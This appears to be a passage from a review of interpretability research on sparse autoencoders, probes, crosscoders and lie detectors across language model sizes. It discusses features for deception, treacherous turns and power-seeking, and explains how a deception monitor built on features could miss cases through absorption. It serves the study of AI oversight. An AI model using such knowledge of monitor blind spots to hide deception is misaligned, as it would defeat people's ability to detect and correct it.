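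The rule is hard to apply to a concept like human oversight of AI. The study used concepts that a single unambiguous word could express, so the team could estimate their frequency by searching for the word, but oversight appears under many descriptions. A rare concept may also lack a feature either because the autoencoder saw too few examples or because the model never learned it. The team could not tell which, because the autoencoders' training text was very similar to the model's own. The model can know about something for which the dictionary has no feature, as it did with some London boroughs.

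### Where the safety-relevant features came from

Templeton and colleagues also searched for features related to deception, power and AI itself. The table lists some of the features they reported and the dictionary each came from.

| Subject | 1-million dictionary | 34-million dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | Secrecy; betrayal; seeming benign but being dangerous underneath | Deceiving others; treacherous turns; biding time and hiding strength |
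| Power | Villainous plots to take over the world; political revolution | Influence and manipulation; desire to seize power; world domination |
| Dangerous AI | AI becoming self-aware and escaping human control | Self-improving AI; AI pursuing a goal with disregard for human values |
| The model itself | AI assistants | Limitations of ChatGPT and other language models |
| Being watched | Spying on or monitoring someone without their knowledge | None listed |

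Both columns of the table describe the same model, Claude 3 Sonnet, and 34 million is the number of features in the dictionary. Anthropic did not publish the model's parameter count, and the study examined no smaller version of it. The table therefore can't show how representations change with model size, or whether the concepts in the right-hand column appear only in larger models. Testing that requires several models with comparable dictionaries.

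A feature that the table lists under one dictionary may also exist in the other. The team usually searched by writing one or a few prompts about a concept and looking at the most active features. They listed what they found under a single dictionary, without reporting whether the others had a counterpart. By the frequency rule, a concept common enough to have a feature in the smallest dictionary should also have one in the largest, although the feature may have split into several. Monitoring is therefore unlikely to be absent from the 34-million dictionary. Text about manipulation probably appears more than once in a million tokens, so the smallest dictionary may well have a feature for it too. The smallest dictionary certainly had features similar to some in the right-hand column. For example, its feature for "seeming benign but being dangerous underneath" is similar to the one for biding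 one's time.

### New features and recombined ones

Feature splitting could mean that a larger dictionary reveals finer distinctions that the model makes, or that the autoencoder is combining things the model stores separately. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) found evidence of both.

Researchers compared autoencoders of different sizes trained on one layer of GPT-2 Small, an early language model. They tested features from a larger autoencoder by inserting them into a smaller one. A feature that improved the reconstruction carried information the smaller autoencoder had missed. If the reconstruction got worse, the smaller autoencoder already had that information and was now counting it twice. Features tended to improve the reconstruction when their cosine similarity to every feature in the smaller autoencoder was below 0.7. By this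 threshold, 657 of the 1,536 features in one autoencoder were new compared with an autoencoder of 768 features. One of the new features responded to the phrase "make sure". The smaller autoencoder had no similar feature, and its reconstruction errors were noticeably larger on text where this one was active.

The other features overlapped with existing ones, some with several at once. To see whether these were combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the directions in a dictionary of 49,152 features, which broke each direction into about four parts on average. The parts of a feature for Albert Einstein included science, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the parts accounted for only 55% of the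 variance in the directions, so the Einstein feature may also contain something specific to Einstein.

The penalty in the loss explains why an autoencoder would combine features. In the earlier example, the dictionary used the values 4 and 3 for a blue square, for a penalty of 0.7. Suppose a larger dictionary adds the direction (0.8, 0.6), which has length 1. It can rebuild (4, 3) with a single value of 5, which reduces the penalty to 0.5. The autoencoder then has a feature for blue squares, even though the model has directions only for blue and square. Similarly, a feature for self-improving AI could be a combination of a feature for AI and one for improvement. Finding it in a dictionary does not establish that the model has a separate direction for the concept.

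Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, give a more optimistic account. They assume that every activation is a sum of a few features from a fixed list, and prove that, under certain conditions, a dictionary too small for the whole list will contain approximately the most common features. Their theory limits the number of features active at once instead of penalising activity. If the limit is high enough for blue and square to appear together, adding a feature for blue squares has no benefit.

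The theory predicts that most features in a small dictionary should also appear in larger ones. In tests on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers, about 70% of the features in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 features had a match in all five larger dictionaries, the largest of which had 131,072. The theory also predicts that a broad feature lost through splitting should return when the dictionary becomes large enough to hold it alongside its narrower versions. In three hierarchies, including geography and species, the dictionaries recovered every level best at one of the two largest sizes. Some broad features disappeared at middle sizes and returned at larger ones.

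These results make it less likely that splitting is just an artefact. However, 30% of the features did not persist, and embedding models may differ from the middle layers of a chatbot. Peng and colleagues also stress that the limit on active features has to be about right.

### Features that fail to respond

Absorption is a different problem, in which a feature seems to represent a general concept but doesn't activate on some instances of it. The same penalty can cause it. Suppose that the word "snake" adds (4, 0) to an activation and that starting with S adds (0, 3). Every snake token then has the activation (4, 3). The autoencoder can use (0.8, 0.6) as its direction for snakes and leave the S feature at zero, which again lowers the penalty from 0.7 to 0.5. The S feature still activates on "sand" and "silver", so a researcher who checks only a few examples will think that it detects S at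 the start of any word.

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) tested how well features identify the first letter of a word, a task where the correct answer is always known. They compared linear probes with features from Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders for Google's Gemma models. The features varied widely in accuracy, and no autoencoder matched the probes. In one case, the first-letter feature did not activate, while another feature carried the information about the letter and influenced the model's answer. Adjusting the autoencoder's settings reduced this problem, called absorption, but did not eliminate it.

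To measure absorption, researchers must separate it from splitting. *Tree SAE* (2026) describes a procedure in which they find the dictionary feature that best predicts a letter, then check whether adding more features helps. If another feature raises the F1 score by more than 0.03, they count it as part of a split. The F1 score combines the share of true cases that a classifier finds with the share of its detections that are correct. *SAEBench* (2025), a standard set of tests for autoencoders, then identifies words where all these main features fail to capture the letter and other features compensate.

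If absorption affects deception in the same way, a general deception feature might not respond to phishing emails because the dictionary has a separate feature for phishing. A researcher who monitored only the general feature would miss those emails. Monitoring several related features reduces this risk, and so does using a probe, since the information is still in the activation. Broad features returned in Peng and colleagues' larger dictionaries, which suggests that size can help too, although the researchers did not test deception.

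### Concepts that need more than one direction

Autoencoders look for individual directions, but some features of a model have several dimensions, such as the circle of weekdays. An autoencoder can cover a circle with many features, each responding to a short arc. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath worried that this could use up most of a large dictionary. Suppose that the frequency of the kth most common feature falls as k^−(1+α), and that using n dictionary entries for a curved feature reduces the error on it as n^−β. If β is smaller than α, the number of different features that N entries represent grows only as

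N^((1+β)/(1+α))

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, a dictionary 32 times as large would represent only about 11 times as many features. In one simulation, a single very common curved feature took up so much of the dictionary that 100 million entries covered only 3 million features.

They also found reasons to doubt that this happens in practice. The value β = 0.05 comes from hollow spheres, on which a feature always has the same strength. When strength varied too, as it does in real models, the error stopped falling after about two entries per dimension. Entries crowded together on one curve should have nearly identical directions, but the Gemma dictionaries they examined contained few such entries. The Claude results are also somewhat reassuring, because the largest dictionary did not miss more of the moderately common concepts than the 1/N rule predicts, as it should have if crowding were severe.

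Increasing the dictionary size cannot remove a further limit. The encoder splits activations with a flat boundary, so a feature is active on one side and inactive on the other. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation in Sparse Autoencoders*, worked out which concepts such boundaries can isolate. Suppose one direction in a model represents temperature. A single feature can pick out "hot" but not "mild", which requires two features to be active together, one for above freezing and one for below 30 degrees. No set of features that must all be active can pick out "extreme temperatures", because any such set that covers both hot and cold also covers the temperatures between them. A researcher could still detect the concept by checking whether either a "hot" or a "cold" feature is active. Deception might similarly be easy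 to detect with several features even if no single feature represents it.

### Random seeds and random directions

An autoencoder starts training from random numbers, which are set by a random seed. Peng and colleagues acknowledge earlier findings that autoencoders differing only in their seed learn different features. This complicates comparisons between dictionaries, because a feature that appears only in the larger one may be a product of its seed. Templeton and colleagues trained one autoencoder of each size, so they could not separate the effect of size from that of the seed. Peng and colleagues reply that common features should still recur. When they trained autoencoders on different kinds of text, between 26% and 59% of the features matched, while a standard method that does not seek sparse features usually produced no matches. But their autoencoders differed in training text and dictionary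 size, so these figures do not measure agreement between seeds. Training several autoencoders at each size and keeping only the features that recur would directly test whether a difference between sizes is a product of the seed.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether autoencoders recover true features. They created artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 present at a time, and trained autoencoders with dictionaries of 3,200. When some features were much more common than others, three of the four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost exclusively the most common ones. A dictionary with enough room for every feature can still miss most of the rare ones.

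The fourth type, TopK, keeps a fixed number of the largest values for each activation and sets the rest to zero. It recovered 43% of the features in the same test, and 99.9% when all features were equally common. This fits Peng and colleagues' emphasis on limiting how many features are active, and suggests the failure partly depends on the autoencoder's design.

Korznikov and colleagues then trained autoencoders on real models while keeping some of the autoencoders' parts random. In one version, each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. These autoencoders did almost as well as ordinary ones. A language model's descriptions of their features predicted where the features would be active with 88% accuracy, compared with 90% for ordinary training. Some features had abstract labels, such as words expressing kindness. Among tens of thousands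 of directions, a few will match almost any broad concept by chance, and a larger autoencoder has more directions that could match.

The autoencoder could still learn a good deal under this restriction, because a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a cosine of 0.6 with a feature at right angles to that point. Fully random directions did worse on most measures. In one comparison they accounted for 58% of the variance, against 85% with ordinary training, and they were less effective for changing the model's answers about facts. They did as well as ordinary training at identifying broad concepts such as sentiment or language from a single feature. Korznikov and colleagues use these results to criticize how researchers evaluate autoencoders, but do not conclude that the method fails.

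Steering provides some evidence that the features autoencoders find correspond to something the model uses. Templeton and colleagues took seven concepts for which steering with a feature had worked, and tried steering with a difference of means calculated from one or two examples instead. This worked about as well for two of the concepts and failed for the other five, which included secrecy, sycophancy and self-improving AI. But the comparison favored features, because it only used concepts for which they had already worked, and a difference of means would probably improve with more examples. The comparison also did not include partly random dictionaries, which are a necessary baseline given Korznikov and colleagues' results.

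### The case for single neurons

Researchers turned to autoencoders because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. Two publications cast doubt on this premise. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimates in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that roughly 90% of neurons in one open language model have one main function, if their positive and negative activations count separately. Anthropic researchers found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026) that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

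If neurons are understandable, they have an advantage over autoencoder features for studying the effect of model size. The model's architecture fixes the number of neurons, so researchers would not have to choose a dictionary size, and a concept could not seem to appear just because someone had trained a larger autoencoder.

The Claude 3 Sonnet study found evidence for the opposite conclusion. Templeton and colleagues compared a random sample of features from the smallest dictionary with every neuron in the preceding layers. For 82% of the features, no neuron had a correlation above 0.3. They also examined 50 random neurons and 50 random features by hand, and found that the neurons typically responded in several unrelated contexts and were much harder to interpret than the features.

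The two sides may disagree partly because they count different things. A neuron with one function when its activation is positive and another when it is negative will seem to lack a clear meaning to anyone who examines both together. The Anthropic finding is also compatible with superposition, since two concepts that rarely appear together could share a neuron, which would then have a clear meaning in each context but not across all of them. Zhang and colleagues add that a neuron may seem to mix concepts only because people have no word for the one coherent pattern it detects.

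Even if most neurons have one main job, a concept such as oversight may still depend on many neurons. Researchers would then need to find the right combination of neurons, which is again a direction.

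## Comparing models of different sizes and stages of training

Pythia models of every size were trained on the same text in the same order. Each model has 154 publicly released checkpoints, saved between step 0 and step 143,000 of training. Researchers can therefore compare models of different sizes, or follow one model as it learns.

### A jump at 410 million parameters

In *The Birth of Knowledge*, Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025) compared Pythia models of different sizes and at different stages of training. They gave the models 26,074 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and MMLU-Pro, two tests of academic knowledge, and recorded the activation for the last token of each question. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations of the fully trained 12-billion-parameter model.

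A language model wrote a label for each feature after seeing ten questions that activated it. Sawmya and colleagues tested each label by asking the model to use it to distinguish five new questions that activated the feature from five that did not. They kept features with an F1 score above 0.9, which allows at most one false alarm and no misses. They then matched the labels to nine subjects. For example, "Newton's Laws Applications" counted towards physics.

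Sawmya and colleagues used this dictionary on ten Pythia models, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. In models with fewer than 200 million parameters, under 5% of the labelled concepts were active. Between 160 million and 410 million parameters, the share rose by 92.9 percentage points to about 95%, and it stayed high in larger models. The share jumped at the same point in most subjects. In business, a few concepts were active even in the smallest models, but the share fluctuated and only settled above 90% in models with more than a billion parameters. They suggest that a model needs a certain capacity to store concepts of this kind.

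They also used the dictionary on 25 checkpoints of the 12-billion-parameter model.

| Point in training | Share of concepts active |
|---|---|
| First 1,000 steps | Under 3% |
| By step 5,000 | Up 19.4 points |
| Steps 10,000 to 20,000 | Up 17.5 points |
| Steps 20,000 to 30,000 | Down 31.8 points |
| Steps 30,000 to 40,000 | Up 55.9 points |
| Step 143,000 | Over 99% |

### Reasons to doubt the jump

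School subjects are broad and common in text, so even a real threshold for them would be weak evidence about a rarer concept such as human oversight of AI. The labels also matched the subjects only loosely. "Free Radicals and Psychoanalysis" counted towards chemistry, and "Human Perception and Interaction" towards physics. History had only three features: "Social Dynamics and Influence", "Comparative Analysis" and "Ethical and Cultural Positions". All three also counted towards philosophy, so the curves for different subjects would tend to rise together.

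The autoencoder had 512 features but allowed only one to be active for each question, which Sawmya and colleagues chose because it gave the most accurate labels. A concept can therefore seem absent because another feature always scores slightly higher. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a physics question scores 10 on the physics feature and 7 on the law feature in the largest model. A smaller model's activations might differ by a constant amount that adds 5 to every law score. The question would then score 12 on the law feature, so only that feature would be active. If this happened on every question, the physics feature would count as missing, even though its score would still rise for physics questions and a probe could detect it.

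Such mismatches are likely because the dictionary was made for a different model. An activation has 768 numbers in the 160-million-parameter model, 1,024 in the 410-million one and 5,120 in the largest. Sawmya and colleagues therefore rotated each smaller model's activations to match the largest model's as closely as possible. If X holds a smaller model's activations for all the questions and X₁₂ holds the largest model's, they chose the rotation W that minimises

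|XW − X₁₂|

A rotation preserves lengths and angles. It can align two models that arrange the questions similarly, but it cannot stretch or shift the activations to correct other differences.

When Sawmya and colleagues measured the fit, every model scored above 0.90 out of 1 for overall structure. A more local measure, which compares the angles between pairs of questions, was only 0.34 for the smallest model, rose sharply starting at 410 million parameters, and exceeded 0.95 from 2.8 billion parameters upward. The local fit improved at about the size where the concepts seemed to appear.

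The fit might be poor because the small model lacks some concepts. A model that cannot tell physics from law, for example, would arrange the questions differently. But a small model could also have the same concepts in an arrangement that the rotation cannot match. Researchers would need to train a separate dictionary or probe on each model to tell these explanations apart.

The training curve is similarly hard to interpret because the dictionary came from the final checkpoint. The model probably did not lose a large share of its concepts after step 20,000 and regain them after step 30,000. Sawmya and colleagues suggest that its features may have been reorganising, in which case the concepts could have been present in directions the dictionary did not cover. Some features for physics, law and philosophy were also active in the first training steps, when the model had learned almost nothing.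 An active feature is therefore weak evidence that the model represents the concept in the feature's label.

### How a pass mark can create a jump

A measure with a pass mark can make gradual improvement look sudden. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo made this argument about the abilities of language models in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). Suppose a model has to give a ten-digit answer and gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that the whole answer is right is p¹⁰. If p rises from 0.5 to 0.7, this chance rises only from 0.1% to 3%. If p then rises to 0.99, the chance reaches 90%. Someone who marks only whole answers will see almost no ability and then a rapid rise, even if p rises steadily.

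The same thing can happen when researchers count concepts. In this invented example, the average strength of a set of concepts rises by 0.06 from each model to the next, and a concept counts as present if its strength is above 0.5. The strengths follow a bell curve around the average, and the last two columns differ only in the width of that curve.

| Model | Average strength | Present, if the standard deviation is 0.02 | Present, if the standard deviation is 0.2 |
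|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 0% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.41 | 0% | 33% |
| 3 | 0.47 | 7% | 44% |
| 4 | 0.53 | 93% | 56% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 100% | 67% |
| 6 | 0.65 | 100% | 77% |

When the concepts have similar strengths, the share jumps from 7% to 93%, much as it did in Pythia, although nothing unusual happens between models 3 and 4. When the strengths vary more, the share rises gradually. A jump in the share therefore requires either concepts of similar strength or something that changes all their strengths at once.

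Newton's laws and Kantian ethics presumably differ in how often they appear in text, so if models learn common things first, the two concepts should emerge at different model sizes. Nearly all the concepts emerged together, which suggests a common cause, possibly a better fit to the dictionary. But the 410-million-parameter model is about two and a half times as large as the next smaller one, so the concepts could still emerge at somewhat different sizes within that gap.

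The share of features counted as aligned between two models can depend heavily on the cut-off. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues, 2026) compared 12,288 features from one small model with features from another small model that had a different architecture. Each pair's score was the number of tokens that activated both features divided by the number that activated at least one. The best matches scored between 0.23 and 0.41. The paper counted a feature as aligned if its score exceeded 0.35 and concluded that 99.98% of the features were aligned, but a cut-off of 0.42 would have left none aligned.

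Smooth growth can produce a jump, but so can a real threshold. To tell which has occurred, researchers need the scores themselves.

### Separate probes for each model

In their sparse probing experiments, Gurnee and colleagues trained new probes on each of seven Pythia models, which avoids the problem of fitting one model to another. They tested over 100 features, including the language of a passage, the programming language of a file, parts of speech, and facts about people such as their occupation. They limited each probe to at most k neurons and lowered k from 256 to 1 to see how few neurons were enough to detect a feature.

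There was no single model size at which most features appeared. Larger models needed fewer neurons for programming languages and facts about people. Model size made little difference for parts of speech and compound words such as "social security". The smallest models seemed to need the fewest neurons for some of the simplest properties of text.

Feature splitting is one possible reason a probe can do worse on a larger model. A small model might have one neuron for words in capital letters, while a larger one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in computer code and shouting on the internet. A probe for capital letters that can use only one neuron would then do worse on the larger model. A fixed test can therefore make it seem that a larger model has lost a concept when it has learned finer distinctions.

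These results are about how concentrated a representation is. When a feature gains its own neuron in a larger model, a smaller model may already have the same information spread over several neurons. A dedicated neuron can also matter more in a small model. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that were active on French text and set them to zero one at a time. Zeroing one neuron increased the loss on French text by 8% in the 70-million-parameter model, which has about 12,000 neurons, but by only 0.2% in the 6.9-billion-parameter model, which has about 524,000.

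The smallest model therefore represented French and used that representation to predict text. This shows that models with fewer than 200 million parameters can represent properties of a whole passage as well as individual words. It does not refute the jump at 410 million parameters, because French is a different concept from physics or law.

### Moving directions from small models to large ones

If a small model and a large one share concepts, it should be possible to convert a direction from one into a direction that works in the other. Researchers usually do this with an affine map:

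h_large ≈ A h_small + b

Researchers run both models on the same text and choose the matrix A and the constants b that give the closest match between the models' activations. Unlike a rotation, this map can stretch and shift the activations.

In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) fitted such maps in both directions for three pairs of models. To test a map, they ran the first part of one model, converted its activations and ran the rest of the other model on the result. On their own, GPT-2 Small has a loss of 3.07 and GPT-2 Medium has a loss of 2.77. When the small model ran first and the medium one finished, the loss was 3.08. The medium model could evidently use the small one's representations but not make up for what they lacked. The result was worse for Google's Gemma 2 models. The 2-billion-parameter model had a loss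 of 2.52 and the 9-billion-parameter model 2.36, but the combination had a loss of 3.28.

Chen and colleagues trained probes for eight classification tasks on a 70-million-parameter Pythia model, then used them on converted activations from the 160-million-parameter one. The probes were about as accurate as those trained directly on the larger model. An autoencoder transferred less well from a smaller Gemma model to a larger one. It left 42% of the variance unexplained, compared with 21% without the transfer, partly because the converted directions can only cover as many dimensions as the smaller model has.

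The team used the GPT-2 pair to test which features transfer. They had a language model rewrite sentences, keeping the structure but changing the content, for example by turning a list of fruits into a list of animals. They counted features that were active on every version as structural, such as one for the last comma in a list, and the rest as semantic. Structural features usually transferred fairly well, while semantic ones tended to transfer either very well or very badly. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models may use their extra dimensions mainly for more specific meanings. If so, a concept such as oversight could be missing from a small model, but the test measured only correlations, and only in GPT-2.

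Steering directions gave similarly uneven results. Chen and colleagues calculated a direction for each of several European languages in one of two Gemma models and used it to make the other model reply in that language. This worked well for some languages and poorly for others, and tended to work better for those more common in text.

Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, used the same pair of Gemma models to test behaviour closer to the concerns of AI safety. Their tests included multiple-choice questions about a model's tendencies, such as whether it would say that it can pursue its goals better by being secretive and working unobserved. For most sets of questions, a direction from the 2-billion-parameter model changed the larger model's answers in much the same way as one calculated in the larger model.

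This suggests that the smaller model already has directions that influence answers about secrecy, though these directions might partly represent the difference between answering "yes" and "no". *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) reports similar transfers from Llama 3 models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters to one with 8 billion.

*VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) covers the widest range of sizes, using the Qwen3 models. These models write out their reasoning before they answer, and often stop to doubt a step. Vitenko found a direction in the 1.7-billion-parameter model that makes it continue with a mathematical solution instead of stopping to doubt it. When converted with maps between models, the direction also worked in models with 8, 30 and 235 billion parameters. It reduced the number of paragraphs that began with expressions of doubt by 88–92% and shortened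 the output by 30–35%. Random directions converted with the same maps made the output longer. Vitenko had to tune the steering strength separately for each model.

Reading the larger models was harder than steering them. Vitenko had trained one copy of the small model to describe its activations in words, and another to reconstruct the activations from those descriptions. The reconstructions explained 63% of the variance for the small model, but only 33% and 39% for converted activations from the 8-billion- and 30-billion-parameter models. Vitenko also compared passages where the small and large models differed in how likely they were to express doubt next. The descriptions mostly covered the text given to both models and reflected this difference only weakly, with rank correlations between 0.07 and 0.19.

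A tool built on a small model may therefore miss what is new in a larger one. The steering experiments have a related limit, because they start with a direction found in the small model and so can identify shared concepts but not those that only the large model has. The largest gap, from 1.7 billion to 235 billion parameters, was tested with just one direction. Bello and colleagues leave open whether a model with 100 million parameters could steer one with 70 billion.

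### Following features through training

During training, a concept can change direction, and a dictionary from the final checkpoint may then fail to detect it earlier on. A crosscoder avoids this. It is a sparse autoencoder that reads the activations of several checkpoints at once. Every feature has one value for each token, shared by all checkpoints, but a separate direction in each:

fᵢ = σ(Σ eᵢ(t) · h(t) + bᵢ), summed over the checkpoints t

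ĥ(t) = c(t) + Σ fᵢ dᵢ(t), summed over the features i

Here h(t) is the activation at checkpoint t, and σ sets small values to zero. As in an ordinary autoencoder, the training penalty grows with the length of each direction, so a feature's direction shrinks to nearly zero length at checkpoints where the model does not have the feature. If the length is near zero at the first two checkpoints, 0.4 at the third and 1 at the last, the feature appeared after the second checkpoint and then grew stronger. Because no threshold is applied to the length, it can show whether the feature grew gradually.

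Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints of two Pythia models, one with 160 million parameters and one with 6.9 billion. Most features began to form at about the same point in both models, around step 1,000, after about two billion tokens of training. Before that, the models had mainly learned how often individual tokens and pairs of tokens occur.

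Some features formed abruptly and others gradually. Most also changed direction sharply around step 1,000, ending up almost perpendicular to their earlier direction, and then rotated more slowly for the rest of training. This supports the suspicion that a dictionary from the final checkpoint would miss some concepts present at earlier checkpoints.

More complex features tended to form later. Claude Sonnet 4 rated 100 features for complexity, and its ratings had a correlation of 0.31 with the time at which each feature peaked. In the larger model, features that respond to the previous token formed between about steps 1,000 and 5,000, while most features that depend on the wider context formed between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

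The smaller model, with 160 million parameters, also had interpretable features that affected its behaviour. In "The teachers near the desk are", for example, the verb has to agree with "teachers", not "desk". Features for plural nouns formed first, followed by features that mark the end of the phrase between the noun and the verb. On this and two other tasks, removing a few dozen features was enough to disrupt the model's performance. Yet almost none of the school-subject concepts were active in this model when Sawmya and colleagues used the dictionary from the largest model.

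A model's features can also become more general after its test scores stop improving. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) studied three models with about a billion parameters each. Pythia's accuracy on tests of subject-verb agreement rose from about 50% to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens of training, and then hardly changed, but the features behind its answers did change. Early features detected particular pieces of words, such as "-ans" in "vans", while later ones detected whole categories, such as plural nouns for people or nouns formed from verbs.

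After 6 billion tokens of training, the multilingual model BLOOM had several features that responded to only one language, including one for the main verb in English. Later in training, more features responded to multiple languages. When Bayazit and colleagues compared the ten most influential features for each language, the overlap was significantly higher at 341 billion tokens than at 55 billion, especially among languages written in the Latin alphabet, although accuracy was similar. Some representations therefore became more abstract, in the sense used earlier, while the model's size stayed the same. Arabic and Hindi still shared fewer features with the other languages, and most of the features Hindi did share were for punctuation and brackets.

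### How often a model needs to see something

Training gives a model more examples of everything, so features that appear late may simply be the ones with fewer examples. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, measured this for facts. They studied relations such as a country and its capital, or a musician and their instrument. If s is the activation for the subject and o is the one from which the model predicts the answer, a relation is linear when a single formula works for nearly all its pairs:

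o ≈ Ws + b

The team estimated W and b from eight examples for each relation, then used the formula to edit the subject's activation, for example to make the model predict that Miles Davis played the guitar instead of the trumpet. The share of edits that worked measures how well the formula captures the relation. This share correlated at 0.82 with the average number of times a subject and its object appeared together in the training text. Above a certain average, more than 90% of edits worked.

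| Model | Parameters | Average number of joint appearances needed |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | 7 billion | About 1,000 |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | About 2,000 |
| OLMo-1B | 1 billion | About 4,000 |

The team tested checkpoints of the OLMo models from 41 billion training tokens onwards. Relations above the threshold were linear even at the earliest checkpoint, so the number of examples mattered more than the stage of training.

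The figures also suggest that larger models need fewer examples to form a linear representation, although three models are too few to establish this. Suppose the pairs in a relation appear together once per billion tokens. OLMo-7B would reach its threshold after one trillion tokens, and OLMo-1B after four trillion. A researcher who compared the two models at two trillion tokens would find a linear representation only in the larger one, and could conclude that the relation requires a large model. But if the thresholds hold, training the smaller model for longer would also produce the representation.

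A model can also know a relation without representing it linearly. Given five examples in the prompt, OLMo-7B correctly named the constellation a star belongs to 84% of the time, but only 44% of the edits worked. These stars and constellations had appeared together in the training data only about 21 times on average. A linear representation can also form before the model performs well. At one stage of training, 65% of edits worked for foods and their countries of origin, while the model answered only 42% of the questions correctly.

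These thresholds, like the frequency rule for dictionaries, are hard to apply to deception or oversight because no fixed pair of words marks either concept. Merullo and colleagues left non-factual relations for future work.

### What exists before post-training

The Pythia, OLMo, BLOOM and GPT-J models in these studies are base models, meaning they have been pretrained but not post-trained. Features for grammar, languages, programming languages, occupations and many facts therefore form from ordinary text, so post-training can use them without having to create them. Chen and colleagues cite a 2024 post by Kissane, Krzyzanowski and others, *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*. As its title indicates, autoencoders trained on a model before post-training usually work on it afterwards, which suggests that many features survive post-training.

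Post-training may still affect when a model expresses doubt. Vitenko found that the small Qwen3 model tends to express doubt once it has an answer. Descriptions of its activations mentioned an answer in about 60% of cases just before an expression of doubt, compared with 22.5% before an ordinary step. Vitenko suspects that this pattern comes from reinforcement learning during post-training, but did not test it.

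None of the studies of base models looked specifically for representations of deception, power, the model itself or human oversight. Pretraining text contains plenty of stories about lying and ambition, so representations of deception and power could plausibly form during pretraining. It is less clear whether a model's representation of itself as an assistant could form then, since the model takes on that role during post-training. Researchers could find out when each concept forms by training the same probes on the base and chat versions of models of several sizes.

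## Truth, lying and deception

Researchers have trained lie detectors for models with 1 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters. Some detectors improve steadily as models grow, others do badly only on the smallest models, and one does worse on larger models. These results conflict less than they seem to, because "truth" and "deception" mean different things in different experiments.

### Five things a detector could detect

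If a user asks a model for the capital of Australia and it answers "Sydney", the answer is false regardless of what the model believes. If the model believes that the capital is Canberra, the answer is also a knowing falsehood. The model intends to deceive only if it says "Sydney" to make the user believe it. It could instead be answering a request for wrong answers to put in a quiz. A model can also process text about deception without saying anything false, for example when accurately summarising a spy novel. Templeton and colleagues found features such as those for secrecy and treacherous turns mostly by using prompts about the subject, so these features do not show that Claude 3 Sonnet represents its own lies.

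Belief is especially hard to establish. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, accept any of three kinds of evidence for it. The conversation may contain the fact, for example in a document the model has just read. The model may state the fact reliably once researchers remove a pressure to say otherwise. Or the model may have learned to predict training data that it could not predict well without knowing the fact. Anyone can spot the falsehood by reading the conversation if the evidence is of the first kind, but with the other two kinds, the same sentence can be a lie from one model and honest from another.

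By this definition, a knowing falsehood can be true if the model's own belief is wrong. A model that believes Sydney is the capital of Australia might answer "Canberra" when told to lie. Hollinsworth and colleagues leave intent out of the definition, as do most researchers who build lie detectors. To show intent, an experiment would have to establish that whether the model makes the false statement depends on what it expects the listener to believe. For example, the model might stop making the statement once the user clearly knows the answer.

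### Truth in three sizes of model

Marks and Tegmark studied only the truth or falsehood of simple factual statements. They excluded dishonest opinions and wrong answers that a user had asked for. Besides the sentences about cities and Spanish words, their datasets included number comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". Other versions replaced "larger" with "smaller", or joined two statements with "and" or "or".

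To find where a model stores this information, they gave LLaMA-2-13B the false statement that Chicago is in Canada and replaced its activations, one at a time, with those from the same prompt about Toronto. Replacing activations over the statement's last word and full stop shifted the model's output from "false" towards "true". They used activations from this position in their other experiments.

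They used principal component analysis to plot these activations along the two directions of greatest variation. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the number comparisons clustered by surface details, such as whether the sentence contained "eighty". In the 13-billion model, true and false statements separated, but in opposite directions for the "larger" and "smaller" sentences. In the 70-billion model, they separated in the same direction for both. These plots show only the strongest patterns, so the smallest model could still represent truth along a direction in which its activations vary too little to show up.

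Marks and Tegmark suggest that two features could produce this sequence. One is truth, T. The other, A, goes with truth in one dataset and against it in the other. For the number comparisons, A might indicate that the first number is bigger, which makes "larger" sentences true and "smaller" sentences false. In a simplified version, T and A are at right angles and have length 1, and true and false statements differ by a along T and by b along A. The difference of means in each dataset is then

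w₁ = aT + bA

w₂ = aT − bA

and the cosine of the angle between the two is

(a² − b²) / (a² + b²)

If truth is half as strong as the other feature, the cosine is −0.6, and a probe trained on "larger" sentences tends to label true "smaller" sentences false and false ones true. If the two are equally strong, the cosine is 0 and the probe does no better than chance. If truth is twice as strong, the cosine is 0.6 and the probe tends to be right. A steady increase in the strength of truth can therefore make a failing probe work. Averaging w₁ and w₂ gives aT, which isolates truth even when it is weak. This helps to explain why Marks and Tegmark's probes generalised better when trained on statements together with their opposites.

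The same sequence occurred across the layers of the 13-billion-parameter model. In early layers, city sentences and their negations separated in opposite directions. These directions then became perpendicular, and in later layers they aligned. Comparing model sizes at only one layer could therefore make a concept that forms later in the network look missing.

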